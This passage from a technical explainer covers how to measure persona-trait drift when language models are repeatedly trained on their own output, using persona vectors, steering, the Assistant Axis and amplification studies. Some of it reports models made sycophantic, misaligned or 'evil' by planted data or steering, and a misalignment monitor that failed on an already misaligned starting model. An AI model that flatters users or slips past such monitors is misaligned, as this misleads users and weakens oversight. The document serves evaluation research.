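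When the same researchers asked for evil behaviour as a character description, a dialogue and a story, the directions they got from one model had cosines below 0.5 with each other. The extraction prompts should therefore stay the same, word for word, in every round, as should the judge's thresholds. The evaluator should also record how many answers pass those thresholds. If 900 of 1,000 answers prompted to be serious pass at round 0 and only 150 at round 5, the new direction rests on a small and unusual sample. The drop also shows that the model usually can no longer turn the trait off when asked.

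### Choosing the layer and correcting for scale

Each persona direction is specific to one layer, and there is no single correct layer to use. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, Nghiem and colleagues used layer 16 and *Persona Vectors in Games* used layer 20. When Nghiem and colleagues repeated their analysis at neighbouring layers, the results hardly changed for Llama and Gemma but became noticeably worse for Mistral and Qwen.

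Persona directions can also change abruptly from one layer to the next. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B at depths where the activations for ordinary text showed no comparable change. *Personality Vector* (2025) found that the activations of a Llama model and its personality-trained versions grew less alike with each layer, so an evaluator who moved to a later layer between rounds could record a larger shift without any further training. It is best to choose the layer at round 0, use it in every round, and report one earlier and one later layer as a check.

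Training can also make all the activations larger. Suppose the average activation has length 100 and a projection of 20 at round 0, and length 120 and a projection of 24 at round 3. The raw shift is 4, but the projection's share of the length is still 0.20, so playfulness has not grown relative to the rest of the activation. Most models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, so the share is closer than the raw shift to what affects the later layers.

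Nghiem and colleagues divide every shift by the length of the activation before fine-tuning. This lets them compare models whose activations differ in size by a factor of about 80, but it does not correct for growth during training, because the divisor stays the same. Reporting the shift both as a raw value and as a share of the current activation length makes it possible to compare models and account for that growth.

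### Checking a direction by steering

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, and $c$ sets the strength. With $c = 0.1$ the push is a tenth of the usual length, which means the same thing at round 0 and at round 5 even if the activations have grown.

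If the direction captures playfulness, a positive $c$ should raise the judge's playfulness score and a negative $c$ should lower it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *PERSONA* on ten personality traits, using directions extracted with Chen and colleagues' recipe. The table gives the judge's scores for three of the traits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Pushed away | No steering | Pushed towards | Pushed twice as hard |
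|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Pushing the model along the outgoing direction works well both toward and away from the trait. Pushing it along the self-interest direction has little effect, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. The model's dependability starts so close to the maximum that only pushing away from it is informative.

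A push that is too strong produces garbled or exaggerated text, so Nghiem and colleagues used the strongest push that kept at least 90% of answers coherent at every candidate layer. This was half the usual activation length for three of their four models and a quarter for Gemma. The check also needs a random direction of the same length as a control, since any large push changes the output.

Steering can show that a direction produces the trait, but not that training moved the model along that direction, because several directions can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three "evil" directions all raised the judge's score, although they pointed in quite different ways. Steering the last round's model with the round 0 direction is still a useful check. If the same amount of steering raises playfulness by 40 points at round 0 but only 5 at round 5, and the round 5 model is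 not already near the top of the scale, the round 0 direction has mostly stopped representing playfulness.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona direction covers one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that captures how far a model is from its usual assistant character overall. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model's Assistant Axis is its average activation when answering as itself, minus its average activation over the roles it played fully.

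For a character-trained model, a fall along this axis may be intended. The traits least like the default assistant included "poetic" in Gemma, "nonchalant" in Qwen and "sarcastic" in Llama, and all three are personas in Maiya and colleagues' pipeline. Training a poetic persona, for example, will probably move the model away from the assistant end. A fall would be more worrying for a persona meant to be calm and methodical.

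Lu and colleagues also followed the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual position when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, so a small change in the test prompts could be mistaken for the effect of a training round. Half of the self-generated conversations in Maiya and colleagues' introspection stage prompted the model to reflect on itself, and those transcripts probably lie further from the assistant end than the rest.

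In one test, the model was asked to play a role in the first turn and given a harmful request in the second. The projection in the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The "angel" and "demon" roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon, so distance from the default character does not show whether the new character is a bad one.

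### When the direction comes from another setting

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, mostly using Qwen3-32B. Three things that an evaluator might hope to carry over from English turned out to vary:

- **Direction.** The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate English extractions agreed at 0.969, and two Swahili ones at 0.886, so noise does not explain the gap.
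- **Length.** The difference between the default state and the role-playing states was 23.17 in English and 28.25 in Chinese, and it tended to be smaller in languages with less text on the web.
- **Default position.** Lu and colleagues had set a minimum level on the English axis, below which software pushes the model back towards its usual character. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state was already below that level.

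Translation quality and the judge's skill may also vary by language, and no native speakers checked the translations. But the differences in length and default position mean that a threshold set in one language can fail in another even when the direction carries over well. A developer who finds that a playfulness shift of 4 is harmless in English would need to test that figure on Swahili answers before using it there.

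An English direction still had some use in other languages. Across nine languages, steering away from the assistant end along a language's own axis produced useful help with harmful requests only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

A similar problem can arise between training runs. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on models that began in a normal state, and it never raised an alarm when they applied it to fine-tuning that started from an already misaligned model. Under continued training, a threshold that worked in round 1 may fail by round 4 for the same reason.

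### Length, tone and overlapping traits

If the playful answers used to extract a direction were also longer or more casual than the serious ones, the direction will partly measure length or casualness. Yoo and colleagues checked whether length affected their results by cutting every answer to its first 96 tokens, and the relationship between the default state and the amount of web text in each language hardly changed. An evaluator can make the same cut for a playfulness direction, and can control for tone by writing both prompts in each pair to ask for casual answers, so that only playfulness differs.

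Trait directions also overlap with one another. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted eight persona directions and found that, depending on the model, they spread over the equivalent of only 1.85 to 3.74 independent ones. A rise in one trait will therefore register on others. If the playfulness and informality directions have a cosine of 0.5, the measured shifts $s_1$ and $s_2$ mix the separate amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$:

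$$s_1 = a_1 + 0.5\,a_2, \qquad s_2 = a_2 + 0.5\,a_1.$$

Shifts of 4 for playfulness and 5 for informality then give $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 4$, so half of the apparent rise in playfulness comes from informality. This correction works only if researchers have also extracted the informality direction.

A harder objection is that one direction may be too few. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that it took about ten directions to recover most of the information about which persona a model had in a dialogue. Each persona combined four attributes, so a single trait such as playfulness may need fewer. Even so, a projection that stays flat across rounds is weak evidence that the trait has not changed, and the evaluator should not use it to overrule a judge or human readers who see a difference.

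### When projection and behaviour separate

A projection has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising after the judge's score has stopped. If a model scores 88, 94, 95 and 95 over four rounds while its projection shift goes from 3 to 5, 7 and 9, the judge's score may have reached its ceiling while the answers become more extreme, or the extra shift may have no effect on the answers. Pairwise comparisons between the answers from rounds 2 and 4 can distinguish these two cases.

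In Nghiem and colleagues' main experiments, which trained only a small added set of weights, the shift in the projection built up over about 60 steps. When they trained all of the model's weights, the shift levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. A flat projection after round 1 could likewise hide continuing change.

The shift also builds up during harmless training. On a benign dataset, Nghiem and colleagues trained for 626 steps, far longer than in their main runs, and an alarm based only on the size of the shift wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Including the number of training steps in the calculation removed nearly all of these false alarms. Repeated character training has the same problem, because five rounds contain five times as many steps as one. A shift that grows by the same amount each round may come from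 the extra steps alone, so the control branch has to run for as many steps as the main one.

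## What repeated training on a model's own output has done to traits

Maiya and colleagues tested their models before and after the introspection stage, so their results measure the effect of one round of self-generated training on a character built from a full constitution. Experiments with more rounds have covered only simpler traits and biases.

### One round of the full pipeline

One test checks whether a persona persists when the conversation so far is out of character. For each of 500 prompts, the original model, without character training, wrote the first answer as an ordinary helpful assistant, and the character-trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more".

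The researchers scored these follow-ups by fine-tuning a small language model to predict which of the 11 personas gave each answer. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a persona's answers that this classifier identifies with the share of its guesses of that persona that are correct. It ranges from 0 to 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

| Model | After distillation (round 0) | After introspection (round 1) |
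|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The gain came with no obvious loss of quality. A judge model that compared pairs of answers for coherence preferred the round 1 model's answers to the round 0 model's 77% of the time for Llama, 75% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher.

A higher F1 score means the answers became easier to recognise. A model might stay in character more often, show the character more strongly, or use a stock phrase that gives the persona away, and any of these would raise the score. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Distillation used single answers, so the 2,000 ten-turn conversations were probably the model's first examples of keeping up a character over several turns. Conversations written by the teacher might have worked equally well, and Maiya and colleagues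 suggest varying the source of this data.

The test would also be of little use for a second round, because Llama and Gemma already score 0.95 and growth in the trait could raise the score by only 0.05.

### Planting a trait and repeating the loop

Roe and colleagues ran the loop many times but with much simpler traits. An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing, and the title *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* sums up what they found. They planted seven traits, one at a time:

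- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone;
- luckiness, the superstitious optimism described earlier;
- hopelessness;
- sycophancy;
- misanthropy;
- misalignment, planted with examples of reckless financial advice;
- pessimism about NVIDIA's stock.

Their judge was cheap enough to score more than 1,000 models, with 12 questions per trait and the 15-point rule from round 4 onwards.

For each model and trait, the researchers searched for the smallest seed dataset of planted examples that pushed the judge's score past 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and often needed fewer than 30 examples. Their SFT experiments used restarted training by default.

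Luckiness grew in runs with 24 planted examples and 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 planted examples, it decayed almost to zero by round 6. Larger batches gave steadier results. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed about level, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

Sampling error explains part of this. If a model shows a trait in 40% of its answers, the share in a random batch of 30 has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for a batch of 1,000. The next model trains only on that batch, so it can pick up the error. Introspection used 12,000 transcripts, so if a character pipeline behaved like these experiments, it would be in the steady range.

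### Documents instead of answers

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. The next model trained on those documents as plain text, much as a future model might train on web pages. Roe and colleagues ran 270 trials on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twelve trials (4.4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment.

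Here too, growth depended on small batches. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. Some cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so they were less fragile than the SFT cases. When they instead trained one model continuously on its own documents, they found no significant amplification.

### Running the successes again

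The amplified SFT cases were rerun with new random seeds to test whether the growth was repeatable. A rerun counts as reproducing the growth if it passes the 15-point rule. In one case the growth was due to luck, and 0 of 10 reruns reproduced it. In one sycophancy case, 5 of 10 did. The pooled results cover two to four settings for most traits, with ten reruns per setting.

| Trait | Same round 0 model, new seeds afterwards | Round 0 model retrained too |
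|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes. Without it, the success rate is 7 in 110. Apart from the half-successful sycophancy case, all 30 sycophancy reruns failed. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the researchers reran only settings that had already crossed the threshold, and a few had probably crossed it by luck.

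The last column mainly measures how unreliable it is to plant a trait with so few examples, so it doesn't show that amplification almost never happens. Roe and colleagues attribute many of the failures to round 0 models that hardly showed the trait, which left nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, 14 examples barely planted the trait, 16 took the score past 40, and 18 took it past 80. With a curve that steep, retraining with a new random seed often produced a model that hardly showed the trait. A character-trained model has learned its trait from millions of tokens, so the column is weak evidence of how it would behave.

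### Why continued DPO made traits grow

The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B. The researchers first trained a trait into the model with 100 preference pairs, then ran further rounds of 40 to 160 pairs, with $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4. The latest model supplied the chosen answers and the initial model supplied the rejected ones. This setup imitated users who always prefer the newest version.

Under continued training, luckiness grew in every run that used 80 pairs or more per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely moved. When each round restarted from the initial model, scores mostly stayed level. Only one restarted set-up showed growth. It combined a constant learning rate with a large batch, and its scores stopped rising after round 2.

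A simple model of the loop shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let $x_j$ be the strength of the trait at round $j$ above its level in the initial model. Suppose a DPO round moves the model by a fraction $k$ of the difference between the chosen and the rejected answers. That difference is $x_{j-1}$, because the rejected answers come from the initial model. Then

$$x_j^{\text{continued}} = x_{j-1} + k\,x_{j-1}, \qquad x_j^{\text{restarted}} = k\,x_{j-1}.$$

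With an invented starting strength of 10 and $k = 0.3$, the trait's strength rises to 13, 16.9, 22.0 and 28.6 in the continued run, and falls to 3, 0.9 and then almost nothing in the restarted run. The trait grows in the continued run for any positive $k$, but in the restarted run it grows only if $k$ is above 1, so that one round makes the trait stronger than it is in the training examples. Continued SFT has no rejected answers to push the model away from, so on average it should leave $x$ unchanged.

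Roe and colleagues also took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, which makes the difference between chosen and rejected answers much smaller. With $k = 0.3$, the simple model predicts a rise that soon levels off, but they again report reliable amplification. They suggest that successive models can differ in ways that affect DPO training but not the judge's score.

The DPO and SFT runs also began at different levels. Planting a trait with DPO hardly raised its score, so the DPO runs started near the bottom of the scale, with plenty of room to climb 15 points. Some of what counts as amplification in those runs is the model first learning the trait. Even so, their scores kept rising over later rounds, and some runs ended at an extreme level.

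Roe and colleagues tested restarting as a remedy. They also propose mixing SFT on a fixed, curated dataset into the DPO loop, but haven't tried it.

### What the writing lost as traits grew

When a trait grew in the SFT and document experiments, the judge's coherence score usually fell sharply. The clearest case was hopelessness, which rose from about 2 and 4.5 in the untrained models to between 83 and 99 in some runs. By then Llama was writing loops of apologies, and Qwen was repeating single tokens or echoing the prompt. For luckiness, the researchers also tracked the share of characters that were emojis, because the final answers in the amplified SFT run contained little else.

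Perplexity, a common measure of text quality, is low when a model can easily predict the text. Repetition can make it misleadingly low, because the tenth repetition of a phrase is very easy to predict from the nine before it. Roe and colleagues therefore also computed perplexity on short slices of text without the earlier context, so that repetition could not lower the figure.

The clearest damage under DPO was to sentence length, and the bliss model ended up writing strings of short reassurances such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The amplified sycophancy runs, which used SFT, settled into a similar template of telling users they were not just one thing but something grander. In both cases the trait had become a verbal tic, which a coherence judge will often rate as coherent because each sentence is grammatical.

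The branching factor moved in two directions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers and computed

$$\hat B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left[-\frac{1}{T_m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_m}\log p\big(y_t^{(m)}\big)\right]\right),$$

where $T_m$ is the length of answer $m$ and $p(y_t^{(m)})$ is the probability that the model gave to its $t$-th token. An average negative log probability of 0.7 gives a branching factor of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. As luckiness grew under continued DPO, the branching factor rose, so the models were finding more ways to be superstitious and had not settled on one. In three runs it dropped sharply after round 2 or 3, and coherence collapsed in the same runs. They had the weakest restraint relative to their data: 120 pairs at $\beta = 0.025$, and 160 pairs at 0.025 and 0.05.

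Roe and colleagues call the loss of coherence a natural shield, since a model that writes only emojis is unlikely to spread its superstition unnoticed. This protection was weak for sycophancy, even under SFT, because the answers stayed fluent and users may well prefer answers that agree with them.

### Why theory predicts growth

Iterated learning is a way of studying how languages and customs change as people pass them on. Each learner learns from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises the classic result that the transmitted information ends up mirroring the learners' minds.

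In the standard version, a learner starts with a prior probability $P_0(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$, such as "this assistant is playful". After seeing data $d$, it revises these to

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P_0(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P_0(h')}.$$

Suppose there are only two characters, plain with a prior of 0.8 and playful with a prior of 0.2. A plain author jokes in 30% of answers and a playful one in 70%. The chain starts with a playful author. Each learner sees one answer from the previous author, updates the probabilities of the two characters, and samples one to adopt. After a joke, the probability of playful is $0.14/0.38$, or 0.37. After a serious answer, it is $0.06/0.62$, or 0.10. The chance that the first learner is playful is $0.7 \times 0.37 + 0.3 \times 0.10 \approx 0.29$. This chance falls to 0.21 for the second learner and then settles at the prior of 0.20.

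More data slows this down but does not change where it ends. If each batch is large enough to reveal the author's character 99% of the time, the chance of a playful model is 0.95 after one round, 0.79 after five and 0.43 after 20. Guo and colleagues likewise report that, over ten generations of language training, using 50,000 passages per generation slowed the amplification of the models' biases but did not stop it.

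A trait grows beyond the prior only if something sharpens the learner's choice. If each learner simply adopts the more probable character, a learner that sees one answer always chooses plain, and an 80% preference becomes a certainty. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues used this framework to argue that biases in a model's prior are bound to grow when the loop boosts the model's own output strongly enough. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren's team tested the theory by running DPO on a model's own answers and tracking a bias in answer length.

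This theory fits the restarted experiments better than its emphasis on growth suggests. In restarted training, the prior is that of the initial model, which does not include a planted trait. The theory therefore predicts that the planted trait will fade, while the initial model's own leanings return and perhaps grow. Over a few rounds, slow fading with large batches could easily be mistaken for the trait holding steady.

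### Biases that a model already had

Two studies followed biases that models had acquired in their original training. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own synthetic political news over several generations, and its output leaned further and further to the right. The published version reports that this continued even when measures against model collapse worked, and that different sets of neurons were involved in the bias and the collapse. The first version, from October 2024, had reported that two of the three measures tried reduced both bias amplification and model collapse, so the evidence on the remedies is unsettled.

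*How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training*, a reposted excerpt of their text, describes how they also simulated the process with simple probability distributions. Over ten generations, bias grew only when the starting distribution was biased and the learning rule gave extra weight to what that distribution favoured. This matches the theory, in which a learner amplifies bias only if it has both a biased prior and something to sharpen it.

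Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared continued and restarted training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 short human-written biographies spread equally across 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, a model wrote a new set of biographies and the next model trained on them. In the seeded condition, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so only about half of the text was synthetic. In the few-shot condition, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

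The study measured bias by having the model choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for each test biography. For each profession, it compared how often the model chose correctly for men and for women, then combined the differences into one gap in percentage points. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table compares the seeded condition with a control that kept training on the human biographies. Round 0 is the first training on human text.

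| Round | Gap, human text only | Gap, continued | Gap, restarted | MMLU, human text only | MMLU, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 36.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | – | 32.1 |

The gap did not grow in the control, which used human text, and this supports the main claim that synthetic text widened it. Under continued training, the gap grew most for some professions with strong stereotypes. By round 5 the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9 points at round 0.

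The evidence is weaker for the researchers' other conclusion, that bias grows before general ability falls, which would make it an early warning. In the continued run, the gap rose in round 1 while MMLU held steady, but over the next two rounds the gap stayed flat and MMLU lost more than 6 points. MMLU fell almost as far in the control, so most of that loss came from training repeatedly on short biographies, whoever wrote them. The researchers also point out that perplexity kept improving, from 16.1 to 10.6, as bias grew, but they measured it on each round's training text, which was easy to predict because the previous model had written most of it.

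In the few-shot condition, the gap under continued training rose from 13.2 to 18.8 by round 2 and was back at 13.5 by round 5. By then the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6, and it chose the right profession 72% of the time, down from 80%. A model that is losing the ability to tell professions apart can make the same mistakes for men and women, which closes the gap without making the model fairer. A similar loss of ability could explain a trait score that returns to its round 0 level after several rounds.

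Another measure, SoFA, which compares how likely the model finds stereotyped statements about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the continued seeded run. A third measure, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence, ended slightly lower than it began. The control table includes neither measure, so the rise in SoFA could partly come from continued training itself.

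### Where the results still disagree

The origin of the trait explains much of the difference. Roe and colleagues mostly introduced traits that the initial model lacked, and these faded or held steady under imitation. Wang, Proskurina and their co-authors tracked tendencies that the initial model already had, and these grew. The goblins in ChatGPT fit a third pattern, closer to DPO, because the training of one personality rewarded them.

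The results on restarting are harder to reconcile. Restarting removed nearly all growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, but in Proskurina and colleagues' seeded runs the gap still rose by about 5 points. Most of that rise came in the first round, and the gap then fluctuated without a clear trend. This looks more like a one-time effect of switching from human to synthetic text than like compounding growth, and Proskurina and colleagues attribute it more to exposure to synthetic data than to accumulated weight changes. In the few-shot condition, the restarted run even ended with a wider gap than the continued one, 18.9 against 13.5.

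The studies also differ in the size of change they can detect. Proskurina and colleagues tested on 19,600 biographies, and their largest rise was about 7 points. On a 100-point trait scale, Roe and colleagues' rule would not have counted a rise of that size, and their 12 questions could hardly have measured it. Their "mostly idempotent" result therefore means that large jumps were rare. It is compatible with a slow drift of one or two points a round, which would matter for a product that goes through many rounds.

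### What nobody has tested here

None of these studies repeated the whole character pipeline over several rounds, and the longer experiments differ from that pipeline in several ways:

- The planted traits were narrow. A constitution has about ten statements that can pull against each other, such as being playful and staying respectful, and some of them may fade while others grow.
- The prompts were single requests for advice. Introspection includes long conversations between two copies of the model, where a shared habit has many turns in which to build up.
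- The runs scored the planted trait and coherence, so they could not show whether a luckier model had also become more sycophantic.
- The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the DPO runs used one with 4 billion.

Self-ranking, part of the procedure Askell described, adds another untested step. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) shows how that can go wrong even without training. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly criticised and revised their own text for up to ten rounds, the scores they gave it rose much faster than its actual quality. If such rankings were used to choose the DPO pairs, each round would reward whatever the model overrates in its own writing.

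The largest unknown is probably the effect of restoring the constitution to the prompt before every round. If the constitution pulls every model towards the same trait level, scores should level off over repeated rounds. If it instead makes any model a few points more playful than it already was, scores should keep rising. Suppose a model scores 50 for playfulness without the constitution and 62 with it, and each continued SFT round closes half of the difference. If 62 is a fixed target, the model's score without the constitution goes to 56, 59 and 60.5 over three rounds. If the constitution always adds 12 points, the score goes to 56, 62 and 68.

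One round can't show whether the constitution sets a target or adds an increment, because the score moves to 56 either way. A developer could tell them apart by scoring each round's model with and without the constitution in its prompt. Over the rounds, the difference between the two scores shrinks towards zero if the constitution sets a target, and stays at about 12 if it adds an increment.

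## Telling intended strengthening from runaway exaggeration

If a model's playfulness score rises from 50 to 62 over two rounds, the model may now be the livelier assistant the developer wanted, or it may be turning into a caricature. The score alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Five tests based on the measures described so far can, if the developer sets each test's limits before round 1.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
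|---|---|---|
| Level | The score on inviting prompts is inside the range fixed in advance, say 55 to 70, and few answers score above 80. | The score leaves the range, or stays inside it only because plain answers offset caricatures. |
| Growth | Each round adds less than the one before, and the projected end point is inside the range. | Each round adds as much as the one before, or more. |
| Spillover | The trait stays near its round 0 level on prompts that don't invite it. | The trait rises on those prompts too. |
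| Coherence and variety | Coherence, sentence length and the spread between answers to one prompt stay close to round 0. | Any of them falls by more than the noise. |
| Off-target traits | Other traits stay within a margin, say 5 points, of the control branch. | Honesty, refusals or another trait moves outside the margin. |

A model that fails only the level test has overshot, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the trait is above its intended level and the model also fails the test for growth, spillover, or coherence and variety, the problem is runaway exaggeration. Failing the growth test while the score is still in range is an early warning. An off-target change may be unrelated to exaggeration, but it can still be a reason to hold back the round. Any of the tests can be inconclusive when the measurements are too noisy.

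### How precisely a level can be set

The level test needs a number for the intended strength of the trait. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely researchers can reach a chosen number. They trained a small add-on network that shifts a model's activations while it writes, and measured how strongly each trait showed at different settings, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring it from 0 to 100. For seven traits, including humour and sycophancy, they aimed for average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and checked the results on ten new questions per trait.

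Depending on the base model, 14 to 22 of the 28 requests were achievable, and the results for these missed their targets by 4.7 to 6.2 points on average. Requests for sycophancy in Qwen3-8B produced scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Since a method designed to hit a specific number misses by about 5 points, a target range for character training should probably be at least 10 points wide.

The same technique could also produce the sample answers of varying strength that a developer needs in order to choose the range.

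Jin and colleagues set a target for the average score, but a model can average 60 by writing a plain answer half the time and a caricature the other half. The table therefore also limits the share of answers that score above 80, the point at which an answer counts as overdone under the playfulness rubric.

### Extrapolating growth

Suppose two models both start at 40. Over the next three rounds, one scores 52, 58 and 61, and the other scores 44, 50 and 59. Both pass the level test because they finish inside the range of 55 to 70. The increments, meaning the points added in each round, are 12, 6 and 3 for the first model and 4, 6 and 9 for the second. We can call these the settling run and the accelerating run.

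The settling run adds 12, 6 and 3 points, so each increment is half the one before. If $s_k$ is the latest score, $d_k$ the latest increment and $r$ the ratio between successive increments, the remaining increments add up to a finite amount whenever $r$ is below 1, and the score heads for

$$L = s_k + d_k\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ this gives $61 + 3 = 64$, which is inside the range. The accelerating run adds 4, 6 and 9 points, so $r = 1.5$ and the projected scores have no limit. At that ratio the next three scores would be 72.5, 92.8 and 123, and the last is impossible on a 100-point scale.

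The ceiling distorts the arithmetic before a score reaches it, because a model at 95 has only 5 points left to gain. The log-odds scale removes the ceiling by converting a score $s$ to

$$\ell = \ln\frac{s}{100-s}.$$

A score of 50 becomes 0, and each further step towards 100 takes up more room. Here are both runs on both scales.

| Run | Scale | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Increments |
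|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Points | 40 | 52 | 58 | 61 | 12, 6, 3 |
| Settling | Log-odds | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.49, 0.24, 0.12 |
| Accelerating | Points | 40 | 44 | 50 | 59 | 4, 6, 9 |
| Accelerating | Log-odds | −0.41 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.36 |

After the conversion, the settling run's increments still halve, and its limit converts back to about 64. The accelerating run's increments still grow by half, but its projected scores are now 71, 85 and 95, which are at least possible.

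Converting scores to log-odds therefore changes little in the middle of the scale, but near the top it can reverse the conclusion. A run that scores 80, 88, 93 and 96 gains 8, 5 and 3 points and seems to be settling. On the log-odds scale the gains are 0.61, 0.59 and 0.59, so the trait is growing at a nearly constant rate and the apparent slowdown comes from the ceiling. The conversion also magnifies noise near the ceiling. An error of 2 points corresponds to about 0.08 in log-odds at a score of 60 and about 0.5 at 96. For scores that high, pairwise comparisons between rounds are a better guide than either scale.

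### What a standard error of 2 does to the projection

So far we have treated the scores as exact. Suppose instead that each has an independent standard error of 2 points. The settling run's last increment is 3 points, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5. The trait may already have stopped growing, or it may have grown by more than the 6 points of the round before.

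The projected limit is even less certain. If the round 3 score had been one standard error higher, at 63, the last two increments would be 6 and 5, and the formula would give a limit of 88. If it had been one standard error lower, at 59, the increments would be 6 and 1, and the limit would be about 59. Ordinary noise in a single score can thus change the forecast from harmless to extreme, so a developer should report this range with any limit.

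Comparing the last increment with the first is more reliable than comparing neighbouring increments, and has a standard error of 4 points here. In the settling run the increment fell by 9 points, with an interval from −17 to −1, so the slowdown is probably real. In the accelerating run it rose by 5 points, with an interval from −3 to 13, so the acceleration could be noise. If the pattern continued, the rise would be 9.5 points after round 4 and its interval would exclude zero, but by then the score would be 72.5, above the target range.

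The growth test is therefore likely to detect trouble one round too late. The developer can address this by training one round beyond the planned release and using that round only as a forecast. After the extra round, the settling run would score 62.5 and the accelerating run 72.5, a gap large enough to detect even with these noisy scores. A more precise test also helps. The paired design with 600 prompts, described earlier, had a standard error of about 1 point for a change between rounds, which is just small enough to detect an increment of 3 points.

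If the developer stops after round 3 and the model will never write training data again, growth no longer matters and the level decides.

### Where the trait appears

A fixed limit on a trait's score can miss spillover into prompts that don't invite the trait. Suppose playfulness rises from 40 to 60 on inviting prompts and from 8 to 12 on prompts about tax forms and bereavement. A limit of 15 on the uninviting prompts would pass the model, even though playfulness has risen by half on both sets. Another round with the same relative rise would take the uninviting prompts to 18. OpenAI similarly saw goblin mentions rise by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. An evaluator should therefore compare the relative rise on the two sets as well as check the limit.

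Requests to drop the character are a third kind of prompt to include. Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to each, such as to use a neutral tone or not to role-play. Their persona classifier still recognised the trained personas more easily than prompted or steered ones, and more easily after introspection than after distillation alone.

The researchers count this as robustness, which is right if the aim is to stop users from stripping away a careful assistant's values. But if a user asks a humorous assistant for a neutral tone and still gets jokes, that is spillover. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which traits users may switch off.

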